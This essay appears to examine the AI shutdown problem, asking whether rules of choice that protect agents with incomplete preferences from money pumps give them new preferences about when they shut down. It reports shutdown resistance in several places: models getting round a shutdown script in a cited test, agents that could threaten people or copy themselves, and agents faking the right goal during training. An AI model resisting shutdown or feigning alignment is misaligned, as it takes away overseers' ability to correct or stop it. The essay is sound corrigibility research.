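# Does Changing What an Agent Reliably Chooses Give It a New Preference? The Question in the Shutdown Problem

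## The shutdown problem and agents with incomplete preferences

The shutdown problem is a design problem in AI safety. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how to design an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so that it shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. He proposes leaving the agent without any preference about when it shuts down. Other parties can exploit such an agent unless it follows certain rules of choice, and those rules make it pick one option every time where it had no preference before. The proposal depends on whether the agent then has a new preference, because Thornley set out to remove any preference about the time of shutdown.

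The shutdown problem grew out of a broader one. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for what they called a corrigible agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their requirements: the agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive them, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve their ability to correct it as the system evolves. Thornley's version covers little more than the shutdown button, and even that part turns out to be hard to solve.

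Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because they are easier to reach while it is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that can make threats, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power source could use these abilities to resist shutdown. Preferring to shut down early is also a fault, though a less alarming one. It gives the agent a reason to get people to press the shutdown button, for example by behaving in ways they dislike.

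In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley doubts that designers can count on avoiding all this by building an agent that always does what people want. Trainers cannot always tell what an agent is doing, so they may reward the wrong behaviour. Even an agent rewarded only for the right behaviour may learn some other goal, or pretend to have the right one until training ends. Training an agent specifically to be averse to tampering with the button runs into the same problems. In the updated version of the essay, Thornley writes that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that its trainers penalised, and later discover new ones.

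Researchers dispute how readily real systems resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and went on answering between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to comply removed the resistance. Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence about what agents would do when a catastrophe was at stake. That seems right, because models with a task to finish and an unclear instruction about stopping are a poor guide to agents that understand a shutdown request and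 want to defeat it. Thornley's argument starts from the structure of an agent's preferences and does not rest on such tests.

### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

In Thornley's framework, time moves in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent acts, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the possible next states. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, informally one possible life of the agent. Its length is the time at which someone presses the shutdown button, regardless of what else happens to the agent, and "never" counts as a length too. For example, if a car wrecks the agent at step two and someone presses the button at step six, the trajectory has the same length as one in which the agent works undamaged until the button is pressed at step six.

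Agents seldom know which trajectory an action will produce, so the framework also includes lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that gives that trajectory probability 1. An "option" is anything the agent can choose, whether an action, a trajectory or a lottery.

People disagree about what it is for an agent to prefer one option to another. Some accounts appeal to feelings, others to internal representations of reward or to judgements of value. Thornley's essay uses a behavioural definition, on which an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X in a choice between the two. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them.

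An agent that lacks a preference between two options either is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. It is indifferent if every improvement or worsening of either option would give it a preference. For example, you have no preference between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills, but you will prefer one if someone adds a dollar to it or removes a dollar from the other. The agent has a preferential gap if its lack of preference would survive at least one improvement or worsening of one of the options. For example, you might have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at certain salaries, and you would probably still have none if the accountant's salary rose by a dollar. In both definitions, an "improvement" of an option is anything the agent prefers to it.

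The would-be clown may have a ranking but not have worked it out yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this type of incompleteness, in which a person could arrive at a complete ranking through observation or inference. If most human gaps are like that, the career example is weaker evidence that people have lasting gaps. But it still illustrates what a gap is, and a designer only needs it to be possible for an artificial agent to have one.

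An agent's preferences are complete, or have no gaps, if for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Standard decision theory assumes completeness. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns a number to every option, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so its preferences have no gaps. People often don't need complete preferences to make everyday choices. For example, a person who knows her favourite among five objects doesn't need to rank the other four.

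### Why complete preferences make trouble

Take an agent whose goal is to make money. Let A be a long trajectory in which it makes $2, and A− an equally long one in which it makes $1. The agent prefers A to A−. Without such preferences, it would choose at random among trajectories of the same length and be useless. Let B be a shorter trajectory, in which someone presses the shutdown button earlier. Ideally, the agent would have no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. Thornley proves that an agent with complete preferences cannot lack both preferences while preferring A to A−.

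Suppose that it has no preference between A− and B. Completeness excludes gaps, so the agent is indifferent between them. Indifference gives way to every improvement, and A is an improvement on A−, so the agent prefers A to B. Suppose instead that it has no preference between A and B. Again this must be indifference, and A− is a worsening of A, so the agent prefers B to A−. Writing ≻ for preference and ~ for indifference:

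- if A ≻ A− and A− ~ B, then A ≻ B;
- if A ≻ A− and A ~ B, then B ≻ A−.

So the agent still has at least one preference between a long trajectory and a short one, and a useful agent will have many more. Suppose we add A+, an equally long trajectory in which the agent makes $3, then others in which it makes $4, $5 and so on. The agent can lack a preference between B and at most one trajectory in the series. If the series has a hundred trajectories, the agent has a strict preference in at least ninety-nine of the comparisons with B.

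John Wentworth reaches the same conclusion in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* by considering how the agent would spend resources. It should spend them to turn A− into A, but not to turn either of these into B, or B into either of them. No complete and transitive ranking fits this behaviour, since indifference between A and B and between A− and B would imply indifference between A and A−. Transitivity means, roughly, that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Unlike Thornley, Wentworth tests for a lack of preference by whether the agent refuses to give up either option to get the other. He expressly sets aside the idea of an agent that picks between them at random.

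A preference between a long and a short trajectory matters because the agent can often act on it. Thornley considers a state in which the agent may leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. Trying to prevent the pressing lowers this probability to *f*, and trying to cause it raises the probability to *h*. Let U be the lottery the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P the lottery it expects if the button is pressed. Leaving the button alone yields U with probability 1 − *g*, while trying to prevent the pressing yields U with the greater probability 1 − *f*. An agent that prefers U to P will therefore try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers P to U will try to cause it. According to a further theorem, patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button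 later, and the more patient the agent, the greater the losses it will accept.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that the agent cares about tampering only for what it leads to. Thorstad finds this implausible when a person has already asked the agent to shut down. An agent with some respect for human wishes would distinguish between defying the request and complying with it, and would also take the request as a sign that something bad may happen if it keeps running. Thornley looks for another solution because designers may be unable to train such respect reliably, so the disagreement is largely about how far short of full alignment real agents will fall.

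### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The short proof needs completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can escape it. Thornley's proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), makes these gaps as extensive as the problem requires. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and it has a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different length. A POST-agent can prefer A+ to A and A to A−, which lets it make money competently, while it has a gap between B and each of the three. A large enough pay rise would presumably give the would-be clown a preference, but the updated essay points out that no improvement gives a POST-agent a preference between trajectories of different length.

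The hope is that such an agent will not give up anything to shift probability between early and late shutdown, because it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Tampering with the button nearly always uses some resources, if only time or computing power, so the agent would leave the button alone. POST covers trajectories, but actual choices mostly involve lotteries, so Thornley adds a principle for lotteries, Timestep Dominance. In a later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that POST together with other conditions yields an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over trajectory lengths.

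Thorstad objects that agents should often prefer longer trajectories, because they can use the extra time to go on acting beneficially. An agent that considers only what would be best given each length ignores its own influence on the length. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be glad to have kept the money whether or not he is jailed. Thornley accepts that his agents will sometimes be reckless in this way and argues that any shutdownable agent must be. He compares two choices. In the first, an agent can earn money honestly, or steal more of it and probably be shut down early. In the second, an agent can pay to disable its shutdown button, or just earn money and probably be shut down early. The money and the probabilities are the same in both cases. If these are all the agent cares about, then one that forgoes theft in order to keep running will also disable the button.

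### Rules of choice

An agent's preferences do not by themselves determine what it does, especially when they contain gaps. In a comment beneath Wentworth's post, Thornley distinguishes two other factors. One is a decision rule, which takes the agent's preferences and the available options and returns the options that the agent may choose. Optimality returns an option only if, compared with each alternative, the agent either prefers it or is indifferent. Maximality is more permissive and returns every option except those to which the agent prefers another. The two rules agree when preferences are complete, but they differ when a POST-agent is offered A, A− and B. No option is then optimal, because of the gap between A and B, while both A and B are maximal. If the agent is offered only A− and B, both of those are maximal.

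When the decision rule permits several options, a tie-breaking rule selects one. The agent might choose at random, or it might keep whichever permitted option it already has. The resulting choice policy specifies which option the agent picks, or with what probabilities, in each situation it may face. Suppose two agents both face a choice between A− and B, and one tosses a coin while the other always takes B. It is natural to describe them as having the same gap but breaking the tie differently. Yet if preference is defined as reliable choice, the second agent seems to prefer B to A−.

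Agents with gaps have a practical reason to adopt policies like the second one. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. Philosophers call such a sequence of offers a money pump. A policy of refusing A− after giving up A can protect the agent. The agent then reliably keeps B at the second trade, where it would otherwise have sometimes kept B and sometimes taken A−.

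B is the short trajectory and A− a long one. If reliably picking B amounts to preferring it, the agent now ranks an earlier shutdown above a later one and has an incentive to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a short trajectory, exchanges it for a long one, and is then offered a slightly worse version of the original short one. The same policy makes it reliably keep the long trajectory, and if that amounts to a preference, the agent has an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed. Either preference would remove the lack of preference between short and long trajectories that was supposed to keep the agent neutral. The agent's usefulness also depends on preferences like the one for A over A−, so a change of policy would have to preserve them.

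Thornley describes the agent that avoids the money pump as acting "as if" it preferred B to A−. He leaves open whether this "as if" preference would have the other common features of preference, such as giving up at least a little to shift probability away from A− and towards B.

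## What counts as having a preference

Suppose an agent that used to toss a coin between A− and B now takes B every time. Whether it has come to prefer B depends on what a preference is. People who have argued about the shutdown problem use the word in at least three ways, and economists and philosophers have long defended a fourth. All four accounts agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree when an agent reliably picks an option for some reason other than ranking it higher.

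### Reliable choice

Thornley equates preference with reliable choice. Under the strict standard in Thornley's 2025 paper, an agent has a preference between options only if it chooses deterministically, rather than stochastically with some chance of taking each option.

Under this definition, changing what an agent reliably chooses changes its preferences. If designers replace the agent's coin toss with a rule of always taking B, they have given it a preference for B, whatever their reason, and even if nothing else about the agent changes. A tie-breaking rule that always favours the same side of a pair also counts as a preference. A rule that makes the agent keep B only after it has turned down A is a harder case, because the agent may still toss a coin when it chooses between A− and B without first having turned down A.

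The definition is attractive partly because trainers can observe choices and reward them. Economists usually start from weak preference, which means ranking one option at least as high as another. Thornley doesn't, because weak preference is complicated to define in terms of dispositions to choose. The drawback of his definition is that it settles by stipulation something we might have wanted to find out. Thornley grants that one could quite reasonably say that an agent lacks a preference between two options only if it also won't give up anything to make either more likely.

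### Trade

For Wentworth, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it wouldn't trade either for the other. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes an agent that prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom, so it always keeps the pizza it has. Wentworth once thought that such an agent need not be exploitable and has since changed his mind, but his definition doesn't depend on whether it is.

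Thornley's account and Wentworth's test give different results for an agent that tosses a coin whenever someone offers it a swap. The agent gives up anchovy for mushroom about half the time, and mushroom for anchovy about half the time. According to Thornley, it lacks a preference between the two. By Wentworth's test, it does not qualify as lacking one, because it is willing to give up each pizza to get the other.

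Thornley's definition is hard to apply to the agent that keeps whichever pizza it has. If a choice between anchovy and mushroom counts as the same choice whichever pizza the agent is holding, then the agent sometimes ends up with one and sometimes with the other, so it lacks a preference. If the pizza it is holding is part of the choice, then it picks reliably on each occasion, and its preference reverses whenever someone changes its pizza. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley treats refusing to trade as just one of the rules that an agent with gaps in its preferences might follow. He calls it a "myopic veto rule". The agent has several utility functions, and it turns down a trade if any of them ranks the new option below the current one. On this view, the agent has a gap between the pizzas, and another agent could have the same gap but follow a different rule.

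On Wentworth's account, a reliable choice is only half of the evidence for a preference. Suppose an agent that holds B always refuses to trade it for A−. To learn whether it prefers B, we must also give it A− and offer it B. If it trades, it prefers B, but if it refuses again, it was only keeping what it had. Even refusing both trades doesn't show that the agent has a preferential gap. As *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* points out, an indifferent agent will also refuse both if it requires a small gain before it trades.

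### Payment

Wentworth often looks for preferences by asking whether an agent would spend resources to get one outcome instead of another. In a comment beneath Wentworth's post, Thornley spells this out as a third account, on which an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would spend at least some small amount of resources to shift probability away from Y and towards X.

We can state this in terms of lotteries. Let X− and Y− be slightly worse versions of X and Y, worse because the agent has spent something. The agent can either leave things as they are or pay:

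- leave: X with probability 0.5, Y with probability 0.5;
- pay: X− with probability 0.9, Y− with probability 0.1.

An agent that prefers X to Y will pay to get X instead of Y if the price is low enough. An agent that won't pay a dollar might pay a cent, so a refusal at one price shows only that any preference is too weak to justify that price.

Thornley describes an agent that fetches coffee. A barista will hand it one of two identical cups with equal probability, but the agent could bribe the barista to raise the probability of the left cup to 0.9. In Thornley's version, the agent picks at random when it chooses for itself, and it has no reason to offer the bribe. We can also imagine an agent that always takes the left cup when it chooses for itself but still has no interest in the bribe. On the payment account, this agent has no preference for the left cup, so making an agent's choice reliable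 need not give it a new preference.

An agent's willingness to give something up for a better chance of an outcome is also what matters most for shutdown, since tampering with the shutdown button nearly always requires giving something up. If a policy makes an agent reliably pick B but never makes it sacrifice anything for a better chance of B, its designers seem to have little reason to worry.

### A ranking that explains choice

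Each of these accounts identifies preferences with something the agent does or would do. The economist Michael Mandler separates revealed preferences, which summarise a person's choices, from psychological preferences, which are her judgements about which options are better for her. *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (Mandler 2005) uses this distinction to question the assumption that preferences are complete. A person who has to choose between two options will end up with one of them, so her revealed preferences are complete in a minimal sense, but she may not have judged either option to be at least as good as the other. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) says that incompleteness can arise when a person regards several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide. When those functions conflict, she reaches no overall judgement.

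The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against defining preference by choice in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), because what people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Romeo could have a life with Juliet, but he takes poison because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to that life. For Hausman, a preference is a comparative evaluation that takes in everything the person considers relevant. It explains her choices only in combination with her beliefs.

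An artificial agent might have something similar. Wentworth's post distinguishes the preferences we infer from an agent's behaviour from the goal the agent uses in its search or planning. If an agent works like this, its designers could replace its tie-breaking rule without changing the goal. The agent would then choose differently but still have the same preferences.

A preference can also form after the behaviour. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) discusses people who drift into being lawyers without ever settling on it. Some feel alienated from their own lives and pursuits, while others adapt and develop a preference for being a lawyer because that is what they already are. Both groups practise law, but on the mental account only the second group prefers it, and that preference formed some time after they began to practise. So a policy might eventually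 lead to a preference even if adopting the policy did not amount to forming one.

The mental account is hard to apply to a trained neural network. Nobody knows in advance which part of the network holds its ranking, or whether it has one. A designer who accepts the account therefore still has to rely largely on behaviour, and needs to know which behaviour is evidence of a ranking.

### Habits, tie-breaks and preferences

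Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of taking an option in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). We choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take. We pick when we are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none, as when a shopper reaches for one of many identical tins of soup. The shopper might pick reliably, by always taking the nearest tin. On Thornley's definition she would then prefer the nearest tin, and anyone else who picks reliably would also count as choosing.

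The agent that always takes the left cup might still be indifferent between the cups. We can test this by adding a little coffee to the right cup. If the agent was using position only to break a tie, it will switch to the right cup, however small the addition. If it preferred the left cup, a small enough addition won't change its choice. It might also keep taking the left cup even though it clearly wants more coffee. That suggests a habit that operates regardless of how the agent ranks the cups, whereas a tie-breaking rule applies only when no single option ranks highest.

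This test works less well if the agent has a preferential gap. Suppose it has a gap between A and B but always takes A. We improve B slightly, and it still takes A. An agent that preferred A to B would do the same, so we can't tell which kind of agent it is. Very large improvements are a bit more informative. Most agents that prefer A would switch if B were improved enough, whereas a POST-agent's gap between trajectories of different lengths survives any improvement. But an agent that cared about trajectory length above all else would not switch either.

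A more useful test is to offer the agent a lottery between A and B and see whether it will accept a small loss in exchange for a better chance of A. An agent that prefers A will accept if the loss is small enough. An agent that takes A only to break ties will decline, as long as it ranks the lottery without the loss above the one with it. The table shows how these agents would behave if the improvement to B is small compared with any preference for A.

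| Agent | A or B | A or a slightly better B | A or A+ | Pays a little to make A more likely than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B | A | A | A+ | Yes |
| Is indifferent and breaks ties in favour of A | A | The better B | A+ | No |
| Has a gap and breaks ties in favour of A | A | A | A+ | No |
| Takes A out of pure habit | A | A | A | No |

All four agents take A in the first column, which is why a single pairwise choice tells us so little. The habit row describes an extreme case, since real habits usually give way when enough is at stake.

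In *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006), Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok worked out how much we can learn from choices alone. For each set of options, they consider which ones a person might choose. Suppose she might choose either A− or B when only those two are available, and we then add A, which she prefers to A−. If she was indifferent between A− and B, she will prefer A to both and choose it. If she had a preferential gap between them, she won't choose A−, but she might still choose B.

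This second pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition in economics. Under the axiom, if she might choose either option when offered only A− and B, and might choose B from a larger set that contains A−, then she might also choose A− from the larger set. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker condition that allows for gaps. Someone who satisfies it chooses as if she had a ranking, possibly an incomplete one, and was willing to take any option unless she preferred another available option to it.

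Thornley relies on the same contrast when he explains how to train an agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. Trainers first get it to choose between them at random, which leaves open whether it is indifferent or has a gap. They then train it to choose either lottery reliably as soon as that lottery improves, for example when a possible payment rises from $1 to $2.

These methods need a suitable third option. If A and B were the only options, nothing would count as an improvement of either, and an agent with no preference between them would trivially meet Thornley's definition of indifference. He therefore has to assume that the set of options is rich enough for his definitions to match the usual ones. The methods also need the agent to show that it might take either option. If an agent always breaks ties in favour of A, its choices between A and B look just like those of an agent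 that prefers A.

### Random choice without a gap

An agent with complete preferences can also choose at random. A commenter on Thornley's essay raised this objection using the example of Thompson sampling, an algorithm for choosing between options when you don't know how good they are. Imagine an agent with two slot machines. At each turn, it draws a hypothesis about the payouts at random, giving more weight to the hypotheses it thinks more likely. It plays whichever machine is better according to that hypothesis, then updates its beliefs based on what it wins. The agent might always prefer more money to less, and so have complete preferences over the outcomes, but it will still sometimes play one machine and sometimes the other.

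The test of small improvements would wrongly suggest that the agent has a gap. If someone added a cent to every payout from the first machine, the agent would play that machine slightly more often but wouldn't stop playing the second, so it would still lack a reliable choice. Telling the agent how much each machine pays on average would show that it was only uncertain about the payouts, because it would then always play the better machine.

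Thornley replied that choosing randomly is enough to lack a preference in the relevant sense, because an agent with a preference would reliably choose what it preferred. This is a fair defence of his definition, since the agent has no stable disposition to play one machine over the other. But the agent might still pay to play the machine it currently thinks is better, so the reply doesn't establish what matters for shutdown, which is that the agent won't pay to get one option over another.

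His second reply avoids the word "preference." He argued that if an agent chooses at random between trajectories of different length, it will be easier to train it not to give something up in order to change when it shuts down. The value of random choice then depends on what training produces. The Thompson sampling objection is also weaker when the agent knows what its actions will lead to, because Thompson sampling would then stop producing random choices. In answer to a different worry, Thornley notes that trainers can use environments with no uncertainty about which trajectory will result.

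A related concern is that random choice in current neural networks is only superficial. The network itself is deterministic. It produces numbers, another function turns these into a probability for each action, and the system then picks an action at random using those probabilities. Thornley answers that his definition applies however the randomness comes about. But he calls this a "dissatisfying semantic note", and says the important question is whether an agent that chooses at random will also refuse to make sacrifices.

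### Whether the features occur together

The choice between definitions would matter much less if the different marks of preference always occurred together. In his comment beneath *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley lists several features that occur together in humans. People reliably choose what they prefer, choose arbitrarily when they lack a preference, and give up at least a little to make the options they prefer more likely. He hypothesises that the same features will occur together in artificial agents. If they do, he argues, agents trained to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths will plausibly also decline to give anything up to shift probability between them.

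Thornley later supports part of the hypothesis with a story about an ice cream shop. A wheel decides the flavour of your free ice cream, and you have no preference between the flavours on it. For a dollar, the person behind the counter will bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. Thornley says you will decline, whether your preferences over flavours are complete or incomplete. He generalises this to the principle that an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes prefers not to pay to shift probability between them.

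He argues that violating the principle would be strange. Suppose that on Mondays you can either choose a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you have to use the wheel but can pay to bias it. Someone who was willing to spin the wheel on Monday and to pay on Tuesday would be hard to understand. Paying suggests that she likes some flavours more than others, but then she has no clear reason to leave Monday's choice to the wheel.

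Thornley also expects training to produce agents that satisfy the principle. If an agent takes either of two identical cups at random, its user probably doesn't care which one it takes. The user will therefore dislike the agent spending money to get a particular cup, and trainers will penalise the agent for doing so. Experiments such as those in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) have begun to test whether agents trained to choose at random decline to pay.

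The principle is less obvious for the type of gap that Mandler describes, where an agent has several utility functions that conflict. Suppose that an agent has two, and ranks one lottery above another only when both functions agree. They assign the following values:

| Utility function | A | A− | B | B− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | 10 | 9 |

The functions disagree about A and B, so the agent has a gap between them. If it has an even chance of A and B, the expected utility is 5 on each function. If it pays to have A− with probability 0.9 and B− with probability 0.1, the expected utility is 8 on the first function and 0 on the second. Paying is therefore better on the first function but worse on the second, so the agent also has a gap between the two lotteries, and its ranking doesn't rule out paying. If it broke ties by always choosing the lottery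 with the higher chance of A, it would pay every time. Having a gap doesn't by itself prevent this behaviour, though training might well remove it.

Thornley's principle also supports only an inference from a lack of preference to a refusal to pay. To show that a policy of always taking B gives the agent an incentive to tamper with its shutdown button, we would need to infer a willingness to pay from reliable choice. The principle doesn't support that inference, because it covers only agents that lack a preference, and by Thornley's definition an agent that always takes B has one. The comparison with humans doesn't help much either, since an ordinary customer might always ask for vanilla out of habit but not pay a cent to bias the wheel towards it.

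Artificial agents can have fixed leanings of this sort too. In one demonstration from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), language models asked to write a multiple-choice question leaned heavily towards the letter C instead of spreading their picks evenly. The most capable models could convert random samples from one standard distribution into another and simulate simple pseudo-random number generators, so the paper attributes such failures to a difficulty with generating random numbers. It would be odd to infer that the models rank C above the other letters, or that they would give anything up to get it. For the same reason, a designer who gives an agent a fixed policy can't infer from its reliable choices that it would give anything up to get what it picks, and would have to test for that separately.

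## Rules of choice that avoid exploitation without complete preferences

Two short sequences of choices can leave an agent with preferential gaps worse off than it needed to be. In one, the agent trades A for B and then B for A−. In both, it starts with A, has a gap between B and every version of A, and knows in advance which offers it will receive.

### Two money pumps

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one of these sequences in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson analyses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). We can call it the souring pump, because it ends with a slightly worse, or "soured", version of A:

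- Node 1: keep A, or trade it for B.
- Node 2, if the agent traded: keep B, or trade it for A−.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at each node gets A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. A− is the bad result, because the agent could have kept A, which it prefers to A−. Philosophers call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Trading twice is dominated by keeping A. Getting B is not a mistake, because the agent doesn't prefer A or A− to B.

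Gustafsson calls this pump "non-forcing" because the agent's preferences allow both trades but don't require them. He points out that the pump would be a poor way to make money, since the exploiter might just swap B for A. Still, a competent agent shouldn't run a one-in-four risk of a pure loss.

In the other sequence, the sweetening pump, the last offer is an improved version of A:

- Node 1: keep A, or trade it for B.
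- Node 2, if the agent traded: keep B, or trade it for A+.

Now A is the only dominated result, because the agent could have had A+. B is acceptable, because the agent has a preferential gap between B and A+. The agent that tosses coins does worse here because it ends up with A half the time. When it does, it has passed up an improvement it knew it could get, though this isn't exploitation in the strict sense, since nobody has taken anything from it.

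### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley distinguishes three ways of making a series of choices. A myopic agent assesses each choice in isolation. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, predicting what it would choose at later nodes and taking this into account at earlier ones. A resolute agent settles on a plan and follows it.

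Myopic choice does not protect our agent from exploitation. At each node, the agent has a preferential gap between its two options, so it may take either, and it runs the same risks as the agent that tosses coins.

Backward induction works well when the agent can predict its later choices, but a gap makes them hard to predict. At node 2 of the souring pump, for example, the agent might take A− or keep B. Gustafsson therefore suggests a precautionary version, in which the agent rejects an option if it might lead to something worse than the alternative might, and the reverse isn't true. In the souring pump, trading might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A, so the agent keeps A. In the sweetening pump, trading might lead to A+, which is better than A, and can't lead to anything worse than A, so the agent trades.

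But Gustafsson has a longer money pump for agents that choose this way. The agent again starts with A and can keep it by refusing every offer. A−− is slightly worse than A−, B− is slightly worse than B, and the preferential gaps remain despite these small differences.

- Node 1: take A−, or go on.
- Node 2: take A−−, or go on.
- Node 3: take B, or go on.
- Node 4: take B−, or keep A.

We can work backwards from the end. At node 4, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either. At node 3, going on might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B, so the precautionary agent takes B. At node 2, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and might take either. At node 1, going on might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything better than A−, so the agent takes A− straight away. The pump is forcing because the precautionary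 agent always ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

A resolute agent can plan to refuse all four offers and then do so. Thornley concludes that agents with incomplete preferences must be resolute to avoid money pumps.

Resolute choice has a bad reputation, partly because philosophers often use it to defend cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To stick to a plan to keep A, it must turn down C, which it prefers. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to choose against your own preference at the moment of choice. But an agent with gaps doesn't have to do this, because its plan only settles choices that its preferences leave open.

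Gustafsson separately considers this milder kind of resoluteness, on which you follow a plan you have adopted as long as you don't prefer to deviate from it. He calls it "the Conservative Approach". He accepts that requiring it would block his four-step pump, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about deviating. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and by node 4 the agent can no longer get B, so its earlier refusal of B is a sunk cost. He even denies that an agent's certainty that it will keep B afterwards makes the first trade in the souring pump safe.

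I think this objection is a smaller problem for a designer than for a theory of rationality. Gustafsson argues that the agent may abandon its plan without being irrational, but he doesn't show that sticking to the plan would be irrational. A designer only needs an agent that sticks to its plan, and such an agent avoids the loss without acting against any of its preferences.

### The veto rule and the Caprice Rule

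An agent still needs a way to decide which trades to make. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth proposed the veto rule, which lets any of the agent's utility functions block a trade and doesn't require a plan.

The veto rule is safe in the souring pump. When someone offers B for A, at least one utility function ranks B lower, so the agent keeps A. If it held B, it would also refuse to trade B for A−. In the sweetening pump, though, the agent again refuses B, so it never gets the chance to take A+. It ends up with A every time, which is worse than the coin-tosser, who ends up with A only half the time.

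Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the failure with two people who have to agree on a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy below mushroom and the second ranks it above pepperoni. The first will veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and the second will veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would like the result. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the pair should make a randomised agreement to waive some of their vetoes, which would complete their joint preferences.

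Thornley replied that the veto rule is at fault, not the gaps. He proposed the Caprice Rule, which he named after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. Under this rule, the agent compares whole sequences of trades by their results. It rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a result that is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

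The rule implies two policies, one concerning the past and one concerning the future:

- If the agent has already turned down an option, it won't settle on anything worse than that option.
- If the agent will be able to settle on an option later, it won't settle on anything worse than that option now.

"Worse" here means that the agent strictly prefers the other option. In the souring pump, the Caprice Rule excludes only the sequence that ends in A−. The agent can keep A or trade it for B, but if it trades, it must keep B. In the sweetening pump, the rule excludes the sequence that ends in A. The agent must trade A for B, and can then keep B or take A+.

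The table compares these ways of choosing. Where a rule permits both options, the agent tosses a coin. Brackets show what the agent would do at a node it never reaches by following its rule.

| Way of choosing | Souring pump, node 1 | Souring pump, node 2 | Sweetening pump, node 1 | Sweetening pump, node 2 | Chance of a dominated result (souring, sweetening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at each node | A or B | B or A− | A or B | B or A+ | 1/4, 1/2 |
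| Precautionary backward induction | A | (B or A−) | B | B or A+ | 0, 0 |
| Veto rule | A | (B) | A | (B) | 0, 1 |
| Policy about past options only | A or B | B | A or B | B or A+ | 0, 1/2 |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B | B | B or A+ | 0, 0 |

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule also avoids the four-step pump that exploited the precautionary agent. It refuses A− and A−− because it can choose A later. At node 3, it can take B or go on. If it goes on, it has turned down B, so it won't take B− at node 4 and keeps A instead. It therefore ends up with A or B. Sami Petersen develops a related rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

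### Whether any theorem requires complete preferences

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. An agent with preferential gaps can't be represented this way, so on this view it seems that no such agent could be competent.

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved that agents must be representable as expected utility maximisers to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, that are together necessary and sufficient for representing an agent as an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete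 and transitive. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with incoherent beliefs will accept bets that guarantee a loss, which constrains the agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

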